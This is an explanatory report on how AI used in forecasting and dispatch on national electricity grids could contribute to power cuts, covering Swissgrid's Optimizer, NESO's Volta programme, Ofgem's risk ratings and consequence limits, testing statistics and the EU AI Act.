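# AI for balancing electricity supply and demand on national grids: how it could cause outages and how to limit who is affected

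## How a national grid is kept in balance and where AI is used

Balancing a power grid means keeping the electricity that enters it equal to the electricity that leaves it, from second to second. On a national grid, a system operator does this. The operator predicts how much power customers will use, arranges for enough power stations, batteries and imports to cover it, and corrects any remaining difference by instructing some of them to change their output. Engineers call these instructions dispatch. For decades, operators relied on experienced staff, mathematical optimisation and automatic controls with fixed settings. Some now also use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly software that learns patterns from past data to produce forecasts, recommendations or decisions. An error in that software could contribute to a power cut, but only if the grid's existing safeguards failed to stop it.

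The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so supply and demand have to match at every moment. According to Swissgrid's *Balancing Roadmap Switzerland*, the Swiss grid operator's plan for the years to 2030, a large mismatch can damage equipment, make power stations shut down automatically and, at worst, black out a wide area.

### Frequency and inertia

Mains electricity is alternating current, with a frequency of 50 cycles a second, or hertz (Hz), in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. The large generators in power stations all spin in step with this frequency. When customers draw more power than steam, gas or water is putting into the generators, the extra energy comes from the generators' rotation, so they slow down together and the frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, they speed up and the frequency rises. An operator can therefore judge the balance of a whole country's grid from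 its frequency, and small changes matter a great deal. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, treat a drop of 0.2 Hz on a 60 Hz grid as a major event.

Generators can run safely only within a narrow range of frequencies. If the frequency falls too far, protective equipment disconnects them to prevent damage. That removes more supply, so the frequency falls faster and more generators disconnect. In this way, a shortage of a few per cent can shut down an entire grid.

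The energy in the spinning machines delays this. Engineers call it inertia, and NREL's *Inertia and the Power Grid*, a guide from a US government laboratory, puts its typical effect at a few seconds, long enough for the controls at other power stations to detect a failure and respond. The speed of the initial fall follows from a short formula:

rate of change of frequency = (missing power × nominal frequency) / (2 × stored energy)

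The 2 is there because the energy of a spinning object grows with the square of its speed, so a machine that loses 1% of its energy slows by only about 0.5%. Operators state the stored energy in gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA·s), which for this purpose equal gigawatt-seconds. Suppose a 50 Hz grid with 120 GVA·s of stored energy suddenly loses 1.8 GW of supply. The frequency starts to fall at (1.8 × 50) / (2 × 120) = 0.375 Hz per second. If it kept falling at that rate, it would take 3.2 seconds to reach 48.8 Hz, where British relays begin cutting off customers.

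Until recently, the National Energy System Operator (NESO) kept at least 120 GVA·s of inertia on the grid of Great Britain. Wind farms, solar panels and batteries connect through electronic converters and do not add inertia automatically, so keeping the minimum high means paying conventional stations to run. NESO proposed lowering the minimum to 102 GVA·s and adding 200 MW of fast reserve. The energy regulator, Ofgem, approved the policy in May 2026 after its consultation on the *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025). At 102 GVA·s, the same 1,800 MW loss makes frequency fall at 0.44 Hz per second and leaves 2.7 seconds to respond. In *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, an independent assessment for Ofgem, Bell (2026) broadly accepted the change but asked NESO for clearer evidence. He reasoned that inertia is useful but not indispensable, because any store of energy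 can serve the same purpose if it is large enough and quick enough.

### The defences in order of time

Inertia acts immediately and automatically, but it only slows a fall in frequency. To stop the fall, operators hold reserve, which is generation, storage or flexible demand kept ready to correct an imbalance. In Britain, batteries supply much of the fastest reserve. Dynamic Containment, the British service for sudden losses, has a response time of one second and a duration of up to 15 minutes, according to NESO's *Frequency response services*. The equivalent on continental Europe's shared grid, primary reserve, must reach full output within 30 seconds. According to Swissgrid, the participating countries need 3,450 MW of it in 2026, including 80 MW allocated to Switzerland. Operators size this reserve around the largest secured loss, which is the biggest sudden loss of supply they commit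 to withstanding without cutting anyone off.

The grid went through this sequence when Viking Link, the power cable between Denmark and Britain, failed. According to EDF, an energy supplier, the cable was carrying 1,400 MW when its flow halved instantly and then fell to zero one second later. Inertia from nuclear, gas and pumped-storage stations slowed the drop in frequency. One of the battery services also responded within the first second, and other sources replaced the missing power over the next two hours.

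Batteries run down, so slower reserve has to replace them. In Switzerland, secondary reserve, which follows an automatic signal from the operator, takes over after about five minutes. Tertiary reserve, which the operator calls on separately, can take over after about 15 minutes. Each handover frees the faster reserve for another failure. A second failure is harder to handle if it comes before the handover is complete.

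In Britain, the statutory lower limit for grid frequency is 49.5 Hz. Bell understands that after a large loss of supply the operator accepts a dip as low as 49.2 Hz, if the frequency recovers to above 49.5 Hz within 60 seconds. Automatic demand disconnection begins at 48.8 Hz. Relays cut off blocks of customers in eight stages, each at a lower frequency than the last, to bring demand down to the available supply. The first stage last operated in August 2019. The relays respond only to frequency, so they work the same way whether lightning, a broken cable or a faulty program caused the shortage.

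If disconnection fails to stop the fall, the remaining generators trip and the grid shuts down. Restarting it is slow because most power stations need outside electricity to start generating. Operators begin with the few that can start without it, such as some hydroelectric plants, and use them to energise nearby lines and stations. They reconnect customers in blocks small enough for the running generators to supply.

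A grid can also collapse when supply matches demand. If too much power flows through one line, protection disconnects it, the power shifts to neighbouring lines, and those may overload in turn, which engineers call a cascade. An operator sometimes has time to intervene. Bell gives the example of a line that can carry an overload for 20 minutes before its conductors become too hot. Voltage is another hazard, because generators disconnect when it moves outside their limits. It varies from place to place, unlike frequency, which is nearly the same everywhere. Extra reserve in the wrong part of the country does not relieve an overloaded line and does little to correct a local voltage problem.

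### Four uses of AI

AI also affects grids by consuming electricity. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, forecasts that demand from US data centres will grow from 4 GW to 84 GW by 2030. Whether a country can build enough power stations and lines to meet that demand is a separate question from balancing. Data centres affect balancing when many of them suddenly change their consumption, as any other large load would.

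The main distinction in grid operation is between advisory AI, which recommends actions that a person must approve, and autonomous AI, which acts without a person approving each decision. In an International Energy Agency survey cited by CSIS, 70% of grid operators used AI for managing and planning equipment, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as load forecasting. The operators surveyed preferred to keep software in an advisory role. *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (Yu, 2026), a report to the British government, lists autonomous operation among several capabilities that are "neither mature nor commonplace anywhere in the world today".

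Forecasting is the most familiar use of AI on the grid. Models predict demand and the output of wind and solar farms, from a few minutes to several days ahead. These forecasts affect the flow of power only when a person or another program acts on them. Bad forecasts can leave large gaps between planned and actual power. In Switzerland, where solar forecast errors tend to run in the same direction for hours, the largest gap in the first four months of 2024 reached 1,400 MW. *Active Balancing Meeting* (Loser, 2026) gives 838 MW for the same months of 2025 and 595 MW for 2026. Swissgrid attributes much of the improvement during 2025 to better solar forecasts from electricity suppliers, and since January 2026 it has also paid market participants whose deviations help the overall balance. AI was not necessarily responsible for either change, but Swissgrid does use an AI tool to forecast the national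 imbalance and market prices over the short term, and these forecasts feed directly into its dispatch.

Scheduling means deciding, hours to weeks ahead, which stations will run, how much reserve to hold and which equipment can come out of service for maintenance. Managing these maintenance outages involves a lot of clerical work in California, where the state's grid operator, CAISO, tracks them in a central system. CAISO's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* lists outage management among the core functions of grid operation. Staff had been reading free-form outage reports by hand, often under time pressure. In 2025 CAISO was piloting an assistant called Genie, from the software company OATI, which picks out the relevant terms, matches them with network and weather data and returns an assessment in plain language. Stewart and colleagues describe Genie as a co-pilot for the staff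 who schedule the outages, which makes its role advisory. An error, such as overlooking that two outages together would weaken the same part of the network, might still go undetected until the day the equipment is out.

Dispatch works on a scale of minutes, and Switzerland has gone further than most in using AI for it. Swissgrid's tool, the Optimizer, began as a set of master's theses and entered the control room in May 2024 in an advisory role. Operators were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because they did not have time. According to Steiner, in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, Swissgrid brought in interns to raise the usage rate. Since April 2025 the tool has run on autopilot. It forecasts the coming imbalance, selects the cheapest suitable offers of tertiary reserve and activates them itself, while operators keep an overview and regularly check the results. Because operators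 check its choices afterwards rather than approving them first, this is autonomous AI, though with a narrow job. The providers it calls on have ten minutes to reach full output. According to Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot*, they are used first to keep the faster automatic reserve free for critical situations. If the Optimizer chose badly, that automatic reserve would therefore be the first to make up the difference. Swissinfo reports that the tool has saved €20 million in balancing energy costs.

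The Swiss tool changed from advisory to autonomous because its advice arrived faster than busy staff could use it. Nobody had shown that human approval was unnecessary for safety. Other operators with the same workload will feel the same pressure to remove human approval. NESO is developing AI for forecasting and dispatch in its control room under its Volta programme.

The fourth use is controlling many small devices, such as home batteries, car chargers and thermostats. Software can coordinate thousands of them as if they were one power station, an arrangement known as a virtual power plant. CSIS notes that the US Department of Energy projects such fleets could meet 10–20% of peak demand by 2030. Some of the AI runs on a company's servers and some on the devices. In March 2025 the meter manufacturer Itron announced that it would add NVIDIA processors to its intelligent meter platform, which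 already supports more than 13 million devices. Stewart and colleagues list local load forecasting, voltage adjustment and fault detection among the possible uses. These devices can act within seconds or less. A person can set the rules for a fleet but cannot approve each instruction, so in practice this use is autonomous.

### From a wrong forecast to a power cut

Stewart and colleagues name errors in forecasts of demand and renewable output as an operational risk of AI, because they can cause imbalances and leave too little reserve. In an invented example of how this could lead to a power cut, a grid holds 1,800 MW of fast reserve, to match its largest secured loss, and 1,000 MW of slower reserve. An AI model overstates the next afternoon's solar output by 2,000 MW, perhaps because the weather is unlike anything in its training data.

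A second forecast from a different method should expose the error at this point, and so should a forecaster who finds the figure implausible. Either check can fail, and two models that rely on the same weather data may both be wrong. If the error gets through, the operator schedules too few power stations, which leaves the grid with less inertia as well as less supply.

The next defence is spare capacity. Swissgrid, for instance, sizes its slower reserves using past imbalances and the possible failure of the largest power station, which protects against errors of a familiar size. Meter readings also show the missing solar power during the afternoon, and suppliers can buy more electricity while the market remains open. After it closes, dispatch has to cover the remaining shortfall. A human operator who distrusts the forecast might call for more stations early, whereas an autonomous dispatch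 tool that uses the same forecast could keep ordering too little. Suppose the market provides nothing, dispatch uses all 1,000 MW of slower reserve, and the other 1,000 MW of the shortfall comes out of the fast reserve. Something close to this first stage happened on summer days in 2024, when Swiss imbalances grew so large that Swissgrid activated every available offer of secondary balancing energy, although Swissgrid attributes this to suppliers' solar forecasts and not AI.

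Customers still have power when a 1,800 MW station fails. The fast reserve should have covered the whole loss, but only 800 MW of it remains, so the grid is 1,000 MW short. On a grid with 120 GVA·s of inertia, the frequency could fall to 48.8 Hz in about five to ten seconds, depending on how much less power motors draw as they slow. No operator can act in that time, so relays have to disconnect blocks of customers. If this removes enough demand, everyone else keeps supply.

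An error in the control of small devices would affect the grid more quickly. If faulty software made enough batteries stop discharging at the same moment, operators would have no forecast to check and no time to buy more power. The grid would depend on inertia, the fast reserve and the relays. Bell questions whether the relays are still adequate in Britain. A relay that cuts off a district also cuts off its rooftop solar panels and small generators, so each stage of disconnection may relieve the grid less than intended.

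## Ofgem's example: why a safer AI still needs a limit on its consequences

The relays that disconnect customers when frequency falls act as a consequence limit, a design feature that caps how many customers or megawatts a failure can affect, whatever its cause. A second forecast or a human check is a safeguard, because it makes a failure less likely. In April 2024 Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, argued that an AI that helps balance the grid needs both. The argument is one paragraph in *Use of AI within the energy sector call for input*, a consultation on how energy companies should use AI, and it builds on a table of risk ratings.

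### The ratings and the example

Ofgem treated risk as a combination of how likely a failure is and how bad its results would be. It set out four levels of each and gave every pairing a risk rating.

| Likelihood of failure | Minor inconvenience to small numbers of people | Significant inconvenience to large numbers of people | Major inconvenience to most people | Impact on personal safety or fundamental rights, or significant risk to national security or infrastructure |
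|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected under normal conditions | High | Very high | Very high | Very high |
| Expected some of the time | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |
| Not likely under normal conditions | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
| Possible, but very unlikely | Low | Low | Medium | High |

Ofgem places autonomous, complex and adaptive systems higher on the likelihood scale than rule-based or explainable software in a stable environment. A changing environment moves them higher still. Conditions on a national grid change all the time, so an AI that has learned from past data how to dispatch power stations would start fairly high.

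Ofgem's balancing example is a system that assists operators, so it covers advisory as well as autonomous AI. If the system failed, the grid could become unstable and customers could lose power. Ofgem rated this risk as high or very high, depending on the consequence. It assumed that engineers would already have made failure less likely, but asked for further measures to reduce a failure's effect on grid stability and to limit its consequences, for example by "designing the system to limit the impact to a smaller group of customers".

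In the invented case of the mistaken solar forecast, operators would protect stability by holding some reserve no matter what the AI forecast. A cap on the megawatts of generation the AI could leave unscheduled would limit how many customers might lose power.

Ofgem did not work through its own table, but under it, an AI whose failure is expected some of the time and could seriously endanger infrastructure would be rated very high. If better engineering made failure unlikely under normal conditions, the rating would stay very high. If failure became very unlikely, the rating would drop to high, and the table has no lower row.

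If the likelihood stays the same and only the consequence falls, a failure that causes major inconvenience to most people still rates very high, and one that causes significant inconvenience to large numbers rates high. The rating reaches medium only if the failure would be a minor inconvenience to a few people. Reducing both likelihood and consequence works much better. A very unlikely failure that significantly inconveniences large numbers of people rates low.

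Moving down one row always changes the rating exactly as much as moving one column to the left, so Ofgem gave likelihood and consequence equal weight. The table therefore gives no reason to prefer a consequence limit to a safeguard. The best reason to prefer a limit is probably that engineers can verify it. An AI that controls only 300 MW of batteries can shift the national balance by 600 MW at most, by switching them all from full discharge to full charge. Engineers can confirm that figure from the equipment, but they have no comparable way to confirm that an AI belongs in the bottom row.

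Ofgem also did not specify how small the "smaller group" should be, or the rating at which a company must not use the AI. Nor did it specify how many people must be affected for a failure to fall in the last column. A power cut in a single district can endanger someone who relies on medical equipment at home, so a limit could spare millions of people and the failure would still belong in that column.

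### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose an operator tests a dispatch AI on 200,000 instructions and finds no dangerous ones. If each instruction has the same probability p of being dangerous, independently of the others, the chance of n clean instructions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

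(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. With 200,000 clean instructions, p could still be as high as 0.000015, or about one in 67,000. At that rate, the next 200,000 instructions would contain about three dangerous ones. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot show this.

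The same rule applies to time. An AI that issues an instruction every five minutes issues about 105,000 a year, so it would need nearly two years to issue 200,000. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once a decade, an operator would need 30 years without a failure. Strictly, any major software update would restart the 30-year count.

A simulator can run 30 years of instructions much faster than real time. But the formula holds only if the trials are independent and representative of real operation, and tests of grid software usually meet neither condition.

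Instructions issued on the same afternoon share the same weather and broken equipment. If a day's conditions determine whether the AI fails that day, the number of independent trials is closer to the number of days than to the number of instructions. At one instruction every five minutes, 200,000 instructions cover 694 days. By the rule of three, the AI could still fail on up to 0.4% of days, or one or two days a year.

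Rare conditions are harder to test. Suppose that a dangerous combination, such as unusual weather while a major line is out for repair, occurs on one day in 1,000. The chance that 694 days of testing miss it is 0.999⁶⁹⁴, or about 50%. If the test period includes one such day and the AI copes, that single success is very weak evidence that it would cope again. Reserve also tends to be scarce on such days, and errors tend to do the most damage, so likelihood and consequence can rise together, although the table scores them separately. Engineers can build rare cases into a simulation, but only the cases that somebody has thought of.

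Safeguards have the same difficulty. A checking program that uses the same weather data or simulator as the AI will tend to miss the same errors, so a second check can add much less protection than the first. People need time and attention to check the AI's advice, and the Swiss operators who were too busy to use the Optimizer's advice would hardly have had time to scrutinise it. Ofgem's current guidance, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026), recommends human oversight but warns companies to consider both overconfidence in AI and a lack of trust in it.

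Limits can fail too. A relay may stick, or a technician may enter the wrong cap. But limits are easier to test, because engineers can assume the AI has failed in the worst possible way and check whether the limit holds, without knowing how often such a failure would happen.

### Objections to a limit

One objection is that conventional software and human operators also fail. Ofgem's current guidance overstates the difference when it says that AI systems "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained", whereas other systems may be. A conventional program with just two 64-bit inputs has 2¹²⁸ possible input combinations, far more than anyone could run. The rule of three also applies to anything that people judge by its record alone, including a human dispatcher.

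Conventional software does have an advantage, because engineers can read its rules and reason about cases they have never run. Ofgem points to an international standard, IEC 61508, that sets out established methods for doing this in safety-related systems. With a neural network, engineers have to rely much more on testing.

So the objection makes AI less different from older methods, but it is not an argument against limits. If every kind of controller can fail, every kind needs something to contain the failure. Grid engineers installed disconnection relays for this reason long before AI. An extra limit for AI makes sense where the AI could make a larger or faster mistake. The consultancy Frontier Economics, in *AI in energy*, notes that some applications can affect many people or transactions quickly and act without prior human approval. One example would be a program that sends one wrong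 command to thousands of batteries.

Limits also cost money and can raise emissions. Ofgem suggested in 2024 that better solar forecasts may already have cut carbon emissions, because operators needed less reserve from fossil-fuel stations. Holding extra reserve in case the forecasts fail would undo part of that reduction. A strict cap on how much reserve the Swiss Optimizer could call on would reduce its reported €20 million of savings. A badly designed limit can also cause power cuts, for example if a relay operates when the grid is not short of power.

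Whether a limit is worth its cost depends on how often the AI fails. Suppose that a failure would cut off 10 million customers for a day, and that a limit would reduce this to 500,000. If the failure happens once in 50 years, the limit prevents an average of 190,000 customer-days of lost supply a year. If it happens once in 5,000 years, the average is 1,900, and the money might be better spent on repairing local lines. However, no practical amount of testing can distinguish a system that fails once in 50 years from one that fails once in 5,000.

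A more serious objection is that AI may lower the total risk. Suppose mistakes by staff cause a major power cut every 20 years, and an AI would cause one every 60. If a costly limit led the operator to do without the AI, more customers would lose power. But by the rule of three, the operator would need 180 years of operation without a major power cut to show that the AI was that safe.

Within months, operators can measure only average performance, such as the typical forecast error or the cost of balancing. An AI can improve the average and still make its worst errors larger. A limit lets the operator benefit from the better average while evidence about rare failures is still limited, and the operator can relax it as evidence accumulates. The objection is therefore a reason to avoid limits so expensive that they deter operators from using AI at all, but it does not show that an AI should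 have unlimited control from the start.

The case for a limit is strongest for an AI whose failure could spread across a large part of the country. Careful checking may be enough for an assistant that summarises maintenance reports.

### What became of the idea

In its December 2024 draft guidance, *AI in the energy sector guidance consultation*, Ofgem acknowledged that AI decisions in interlinked infrastructure could cause power outages. It also aimed to avoid placing additional requirements on the companies it licenses.

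The industry wanted the guidance to stay optional. Energy UK (2025), the trade association for energy companies, took the consultation to imply that failing to follow the guidance should not in itself lead to compliance action. According to Ofgem's 2025 summary of the consultation, most respondents supported the approach. Some critics wanted less prescriptive guidance, while others wanted more specific responsibilities for regulated companies. The 42 respondents named in the summary do not include NESO, the grid operator.

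Ofgem softened the text of *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* between the draft and the first edition, published in May 2025. The draft listed "expectations", including that boards would drive their companies' AI arrangements. In the first edition, Ofgem changed the expectations to good practices and wrote only that boards "often" drive such arrangements.

The risk chapter of that edition had neither the table of ratings nor the balancing example. Ofgem instead suggested that companies might use a risk matrix from another source, such as the National Cyber Security Centre. Ofgem did not explain this change when it summarised the consultation. The risk chapter of the May 2026 edition also lacks both.

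The reasoning behind the example survived in a more general form. In both editions Ofgem writes that determining the overall uncertainty of an AI component "may be difficult, and potentially impossible". It expects the wider system of people and equipment around the AI to provide much of the reliability. It says companies should work out how the AI could fail and make sure that this wider system can control and mitigate the consequences. It suggests methods such as engineered protection, human intervention, and monitoring by a different AI, a conventional program or a digital twin (a simulation that runs alongside the real system). Companies are also expected to plan how to recover.

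The 2026 edition covers some of the same points as the lost example. In a passage on AI that controls physical equipment, Ofgem mentions battery storage and energy dispatch and warns of "inappropriate shutdowns, potentially causing a cascading effect". It advises companies to consider how a failure would affect the broader system, and suggests guardrails that keep the equipment in a safe state.

This gives a better reason for consequence limits than Ofgem gave in 2024. If a company can't determine how uncertain an AI component is, it can't be sure which row of the old table the component belongs in. But the advice that follows is weaker, because a company could follow every good practice in the risk chapter without capping the number of customers affected. For example, it could mitigate a failure by restoring supply quickly after the whole country has lost it.

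### Assurance and the sandbox

Ofgem's more recent work concentrates on assurance, the industry's term for evidence that AI performs as intended. In June 2026 it asked companies how they obtain this evidence. Ofgem's *AI assurance* (2026) lists system balancing among the current uses of AI and says that effects can cascade across connected systems. Ofgem asked how much rigour is appropriate for high-impact or safety-critical uses, how companies control risks before deployment, and how they detect and mitigate failures afterwards. It proposed no new requirements and did not ask whether to limit how many customers one AI can affect.

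The responses mostly concerned how to govern AI. Oxera, an economics consultancy, supported a framework suited to the energy market's particular risks and incentives. In *Ofgem AI Assurance Call for Input*, the Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors stressed its members' role in giving boards independent assurance. Frontier Economics proposed what it calls deployment optimisation, which would link general principles to companies' decisions about how each AI application operates. In *Response to Ofgem's Call for Input on AI Assurance* (2026), it accepted that some applications carry more risk but emphasised the benefits for consumers and the wider system. A company could choose a consequence limit as part of deployment optimisation, but if it weighs only its own costs, it may set the limit too high, because most of the cost of a national power cut falls on other people.

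Ofgem has since begun consulting on a proposal to introduce good practice guidance on AI assurance. Such guidance would help companies show that a failure is unlikely and that they would notice one. The rule of three limits how much any such evidence can prove about rare failures.

Ofgem already runs the AI Reg Lab, in which companies discuss a real or hypothetical use of AI with a panel of experts. At the February 2026 session, participants emphasised that governance and assurance are critical, including in national infrastructure. Ofgem is also creating a technical sandbox where companies can run the AI software itself. Its *AI technical sandbox consultation outcome* (2026) describes a 12-month pilot, separate from live systems, with the first tests from early 2027 and a summary of lessons by the end of that year. Taking part will not count as regulatory approval.

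Many of the 32 respondents to the sandbox consultation wanted tests to resemble real operation. They asked Ofgem to examine how AI interacts with existing procedures and to allow artificial data so that companies could test rare situations. These changes would partly address the problem of unrepresentative tests, but the results would still depend on how closely the simulation matches the grid. The IET, a professional body for engineers, advised Ofgem that testing AI safely requires appropriate digital twin models.

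The sandbox could also test limits on the consequences of an AI failure. A company could deliberately make its AI fail in the simulation and measure how many customers would lose supply. Such a test would fit the pilot because Ofgem plans to collect evidence about risks and controls, but the published design does not require one.

On 30 November 2026 the technology trade association techUK called for government and regulators to develop criteria for when AI-supported decisions need extra safeguards (Buckley, 2026, *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*). It also wants a map of where infrastructure companies use AI and who is responsible for it. Ofgem's 2024 table was a rough attempt at such criteria for the energy sector.

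### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes an AI system as high-risk if the developer intends it to be a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. The legal duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 EU legislators agreed on a new date of 2 December 2027. The Act does not apply in Great Britain.

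It is unclear whether the Act covers an AI that balances a grid. Its definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which could include a dispatch tool. In the Act's introductory text, however, the legislators described the safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. Their examples were water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in data centres. An AI that detects dangerous overloads would fit this description. The owner of an AI that selects the cheapest reserve could argue that it is part of the grid's ordinary operation and therefore not a safety component, even if its failure could contribute to a power cut.

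Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical records and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. They must design the system so that people can oversee it and, where appropriate, stop it safely. They must also eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and add controls for risks they cannot eliminate. If a failure seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, they must report it within two days of learning of it.

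An authority could interpret the duty to reduce risks through design as a reason to demand a limit on the consequences of failure. But the Act sets no maximum number of customers or megawatts that a failure may affect, and a developer could try to comply by making failure less likely until the remaining risk was acceptable.

So neither the EU's duties nor Ofgem's good practices on risk require the design that Ofgem described in 2024. In Britain, the firmest limit on a balancing failure is still automatic demand disconnection, which comes from older engineering rules. It acts only after a shortage has developed, and it does not limit how many power stations or batteries a single AI may control.

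## Great Britain's control room: AI that forecasts and advises

NESO is building AI for its control room under a programme called Volta. The tools predict demand, recommend which power stations to run and may eventually plan most of the dispatch process. The first tools are advisory, so the main safeguard against a bad recommendation is an engineer who notices and rejects it. Engineers can do that only if they have enough time, information and practice.

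### The three main projects

The Real Time Predictor is a joint project with the University of Oxford and IBM, according to NESO's *The Volta programme*. It is meant to forecast demand over the short period for which engineers are issuing instructions. In *Volta programme*, the programme's manager, Ahmadi, describes a planned change to such forecasts, in which models would use recent data and outside conditions to produce a range of possible paths for demand, each with a probability, instead of a single line. Engineers could then see how large an error might be and in which direction. Nobody approves a forecast as they would an instruction, but it affects the grid through the decisions that engineers and other programs base on it. ENA's *Volta* entry in the network companies' register of innovation work lists the project as live, with a cost of £1.6 million. No figures for the predictor's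 accuracy appear to be public.

The Advanced Scheduling Adviser deals with an earlier stage. From a day ahead until four hours ahead, engineers decide which generators should run, in a process of 47 largely manual steps. They collect data from several sources, compare expected supply with expected demand, and repeat the analysis as conditions change. NESO's *Volta* (2025), the project's registration document, sets out a £1 million proof of concept by Faculty AI. The user enters a half-hour period, and the software recommends generators for each peak and trough in demand over the next 4 to 24 hours, with reasons for the selection. Engineers can change the settings and ask for new recommendations, and they make the final decision.

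NESO planned to build this proof of concept on fixed historical data. It aimed to reach level 4 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, which corresponds to laboratory research, and wrote that it was unsure whether the technology would be feasible for the control room. The project was due to end in February 2026. Under Ahmadi's 2025 roadmap, the adviser and the predictor would then run in the control room during 2026 in shadow mode, using live data but with no effect on the grid. NESO does not appear to have published results from such a trial. Its *Digitalisation Strategy & Action Plan* (2026), in a passage kept from the previous year, still describes Volta's improvements to scheduling in the future tense.

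The Grand Optimiser is the most ambitious of the three and the furthest from use. NESO's partner is Tapestry, an energy project at X, the innovation laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet. They are designing a framework in which separate programs choose energy, reserve and other services. The framework sets the order in which the programs run and how they exchange data. It would take in forecasts and models of generators, international cables and the network, and produce an operating plan, reserve allocations and instructions to power stations, wind farms and batteries. So far the project has produced only an architecture, a development roadmap and a mock-up of the screens. The complete system is due to run in shadow mode in 2027. Ahmadi lists "enhanced or automated operator decision support" among the goals, so NESO has left open how much of the output a person would approve.

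Smaller Volta projects are meant to check the larger ones. The Smith Institute, a mathematical consultancy, is working on verification and validation. ENA also reports that a comparison with other countries' grid operators is complete and produced 20 recommendations for the programme.

### What the 200,000 instructions are

Supporters of these tools often cite a tenfold rise in the number of balancing instructions between December 2023 and June 2025, to over 200,000. The UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026) gives this figure without saying what period the total covers. In *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*, Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, reports over 200,000 actions "during June 2026 alone", so the government's figure is almost certainly a monthly count. The two dates are a year apart, so either the number hardly grew in that year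 or one of the dates is wrong.

The instructions are probably what NESO calls bid-offer acceptances. In the Balancing Mechanism, Britain's market for last-minute changes, the owners of power stations and batteries state a price for raising or lowering their output. NESO accepts the offers it wants, and each acceptance is an instruction. If so, the count would leave out batteries' automatic response to a fall in frequency and trades NESO makes outside this market. At 200,000 a month, NESO issues an instruction every 13 seconds on average. In December 2023 the average gap was a little over two minutes.

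Most of the growth seems to come from batteries. Between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, according to NESO's *Skip rates*, the daily number of battery instructions rose by 1,347%, while instructions to other small units rose by 72%. The energy involved in battery instructions rose by only 425%, so the average instruction moved little more than a third as much energy as before.

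Much of the tenfold rise is a result of automation, because NESO introduced its Open Balancing Platform in December 2023. This program, which is separate from Volta, selects batteries and small units and can instruct hundreds of them with one command. The government presents the rise as a sign that the grid is becoming too complex to manage without new tools. Engineers could no longer issue the same instructions by hand, but they are not making ten times as many decisions as they did in 2023.

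NESO still faces pressure to automate further. Battery owners complained that it often skipped their offers, meaning it passed them over for more expensive ones. NESO acknowledged in *Defining, measuring, and addressing skip rates* that difficulties with its older systems had hindered its use of batteries. Dyke reports that the skip rate fell from 43% in January 2025 to 32% that December, and that the easy improvements are mostly finished. Proposed market reforms would also add work. ENA (2026) estimates that they would increase the number of generators on local networks in the Balancing Mechanism from about 200 to about 7,000, and could multiply the amount of data by six.

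### How bad advice gets through

A forecasting model is most reliable on days that resemble its training data. NESO's existing forecasts, which predate Volta, give an idea of how large the errors can be on other days. Watt-Logic's *NESO cutting exports during a low frequency event* (2026), a post on a consultant's blog that is critical of NESO, puts the average error in the demand forecast between November 2024 and the start of December 2025 at 675 MW and the largest at 4,931 MW. If the errors followed a bell curve with that average size, a half-hour with an error of 4,931 MW would occur about once in 10,000 years, but this one occurred within 13 months. Faulty data may explain some of it, but very large errors are probably much more common than a bell curve would predict.

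NESO has acknowledged that its demand forecasting was below standard and gave Ofgem an improvement plan in February 2025. Its older forecasting products include a machine-learning model of national demand, but Watt-Logic's figures do not separate that model's errors from other forecasting errors. Watt-Logic suspects that a demand forecasting error was also involved on the evening of 23 June 2026, when frequency fell below 49.8 Hz several times. Unexpectedly low generation could also have caused these drops.

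The Scheduling Adviser's explanations may not help an engineer catch such an error, because they rely on the same forecast as its recommendations. If the demand forecast for an unusual evening is 3,000 MW too low, the explanation may still correctly describe the recommended stations as the cheapest that meet expected demand and leave a normal margin.

Yu suggests training models on simulated emergencies as well as real operations, including the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, to create the "world's most experienced control room operator". This would help mainly with emergencies similar to the simulated ones.

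A model can also become less accurate while its software stays the same, because the grid changes. Engineers call this drift. A model trained on demand data from before most homes in an area had solar panels will overestimate demand on sunny afternoons. Drift usually builds up slowly, and staff can correct for it if someone compares forecasts with results. Market reforms can cause it suddenly. If several thousand small generators join the Balancing Mechanism quickly, past data about how the market responds may become much less useful. Volta addresses drift with adaptive models and automated performance monitoring. These should follow changes in the grid better, but a model that keeps changing is harder to test, because part of its record comes from earlier versions.

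Wrong input data can mislead even an accurate model. For example, a battery's power is a poor guide to how long it can keep running. If a program counts on 500 MW of batteries for two hours when they hold enough energy for only one, the operator has to replace 500 MW at short notice when they run out. Until recently, NESO had limited information about how much energy each battery could deliver. A change to the industry's technical rules required owners to start providing it by 5 November 2026. The new data will reduce such errors if owners report accurately. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026), a summary of lessons from its expert sessions, warns that AI can worsen the effects of poor data. It also advises companies not to rely on a recommendation for a major investment if nobody can explain or challenge it.

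Engineers' trust in the tool matters as much as its accuracy. Suppose that the manual process produces ten bad schedules a year and colleagues catch nine of them. An AI produces only four, but engineers have become used to good advice and catch only two. Two bad schedules now reach the grid each year instead of one, even though the AI makes fewer mistakes. Researchers call this tendency to accept a computer's output too readily automation bias. Too little trust also causes problems, because engineers may reject a correct warning or, like the Swiss operators in 2024, leave the tool unused.

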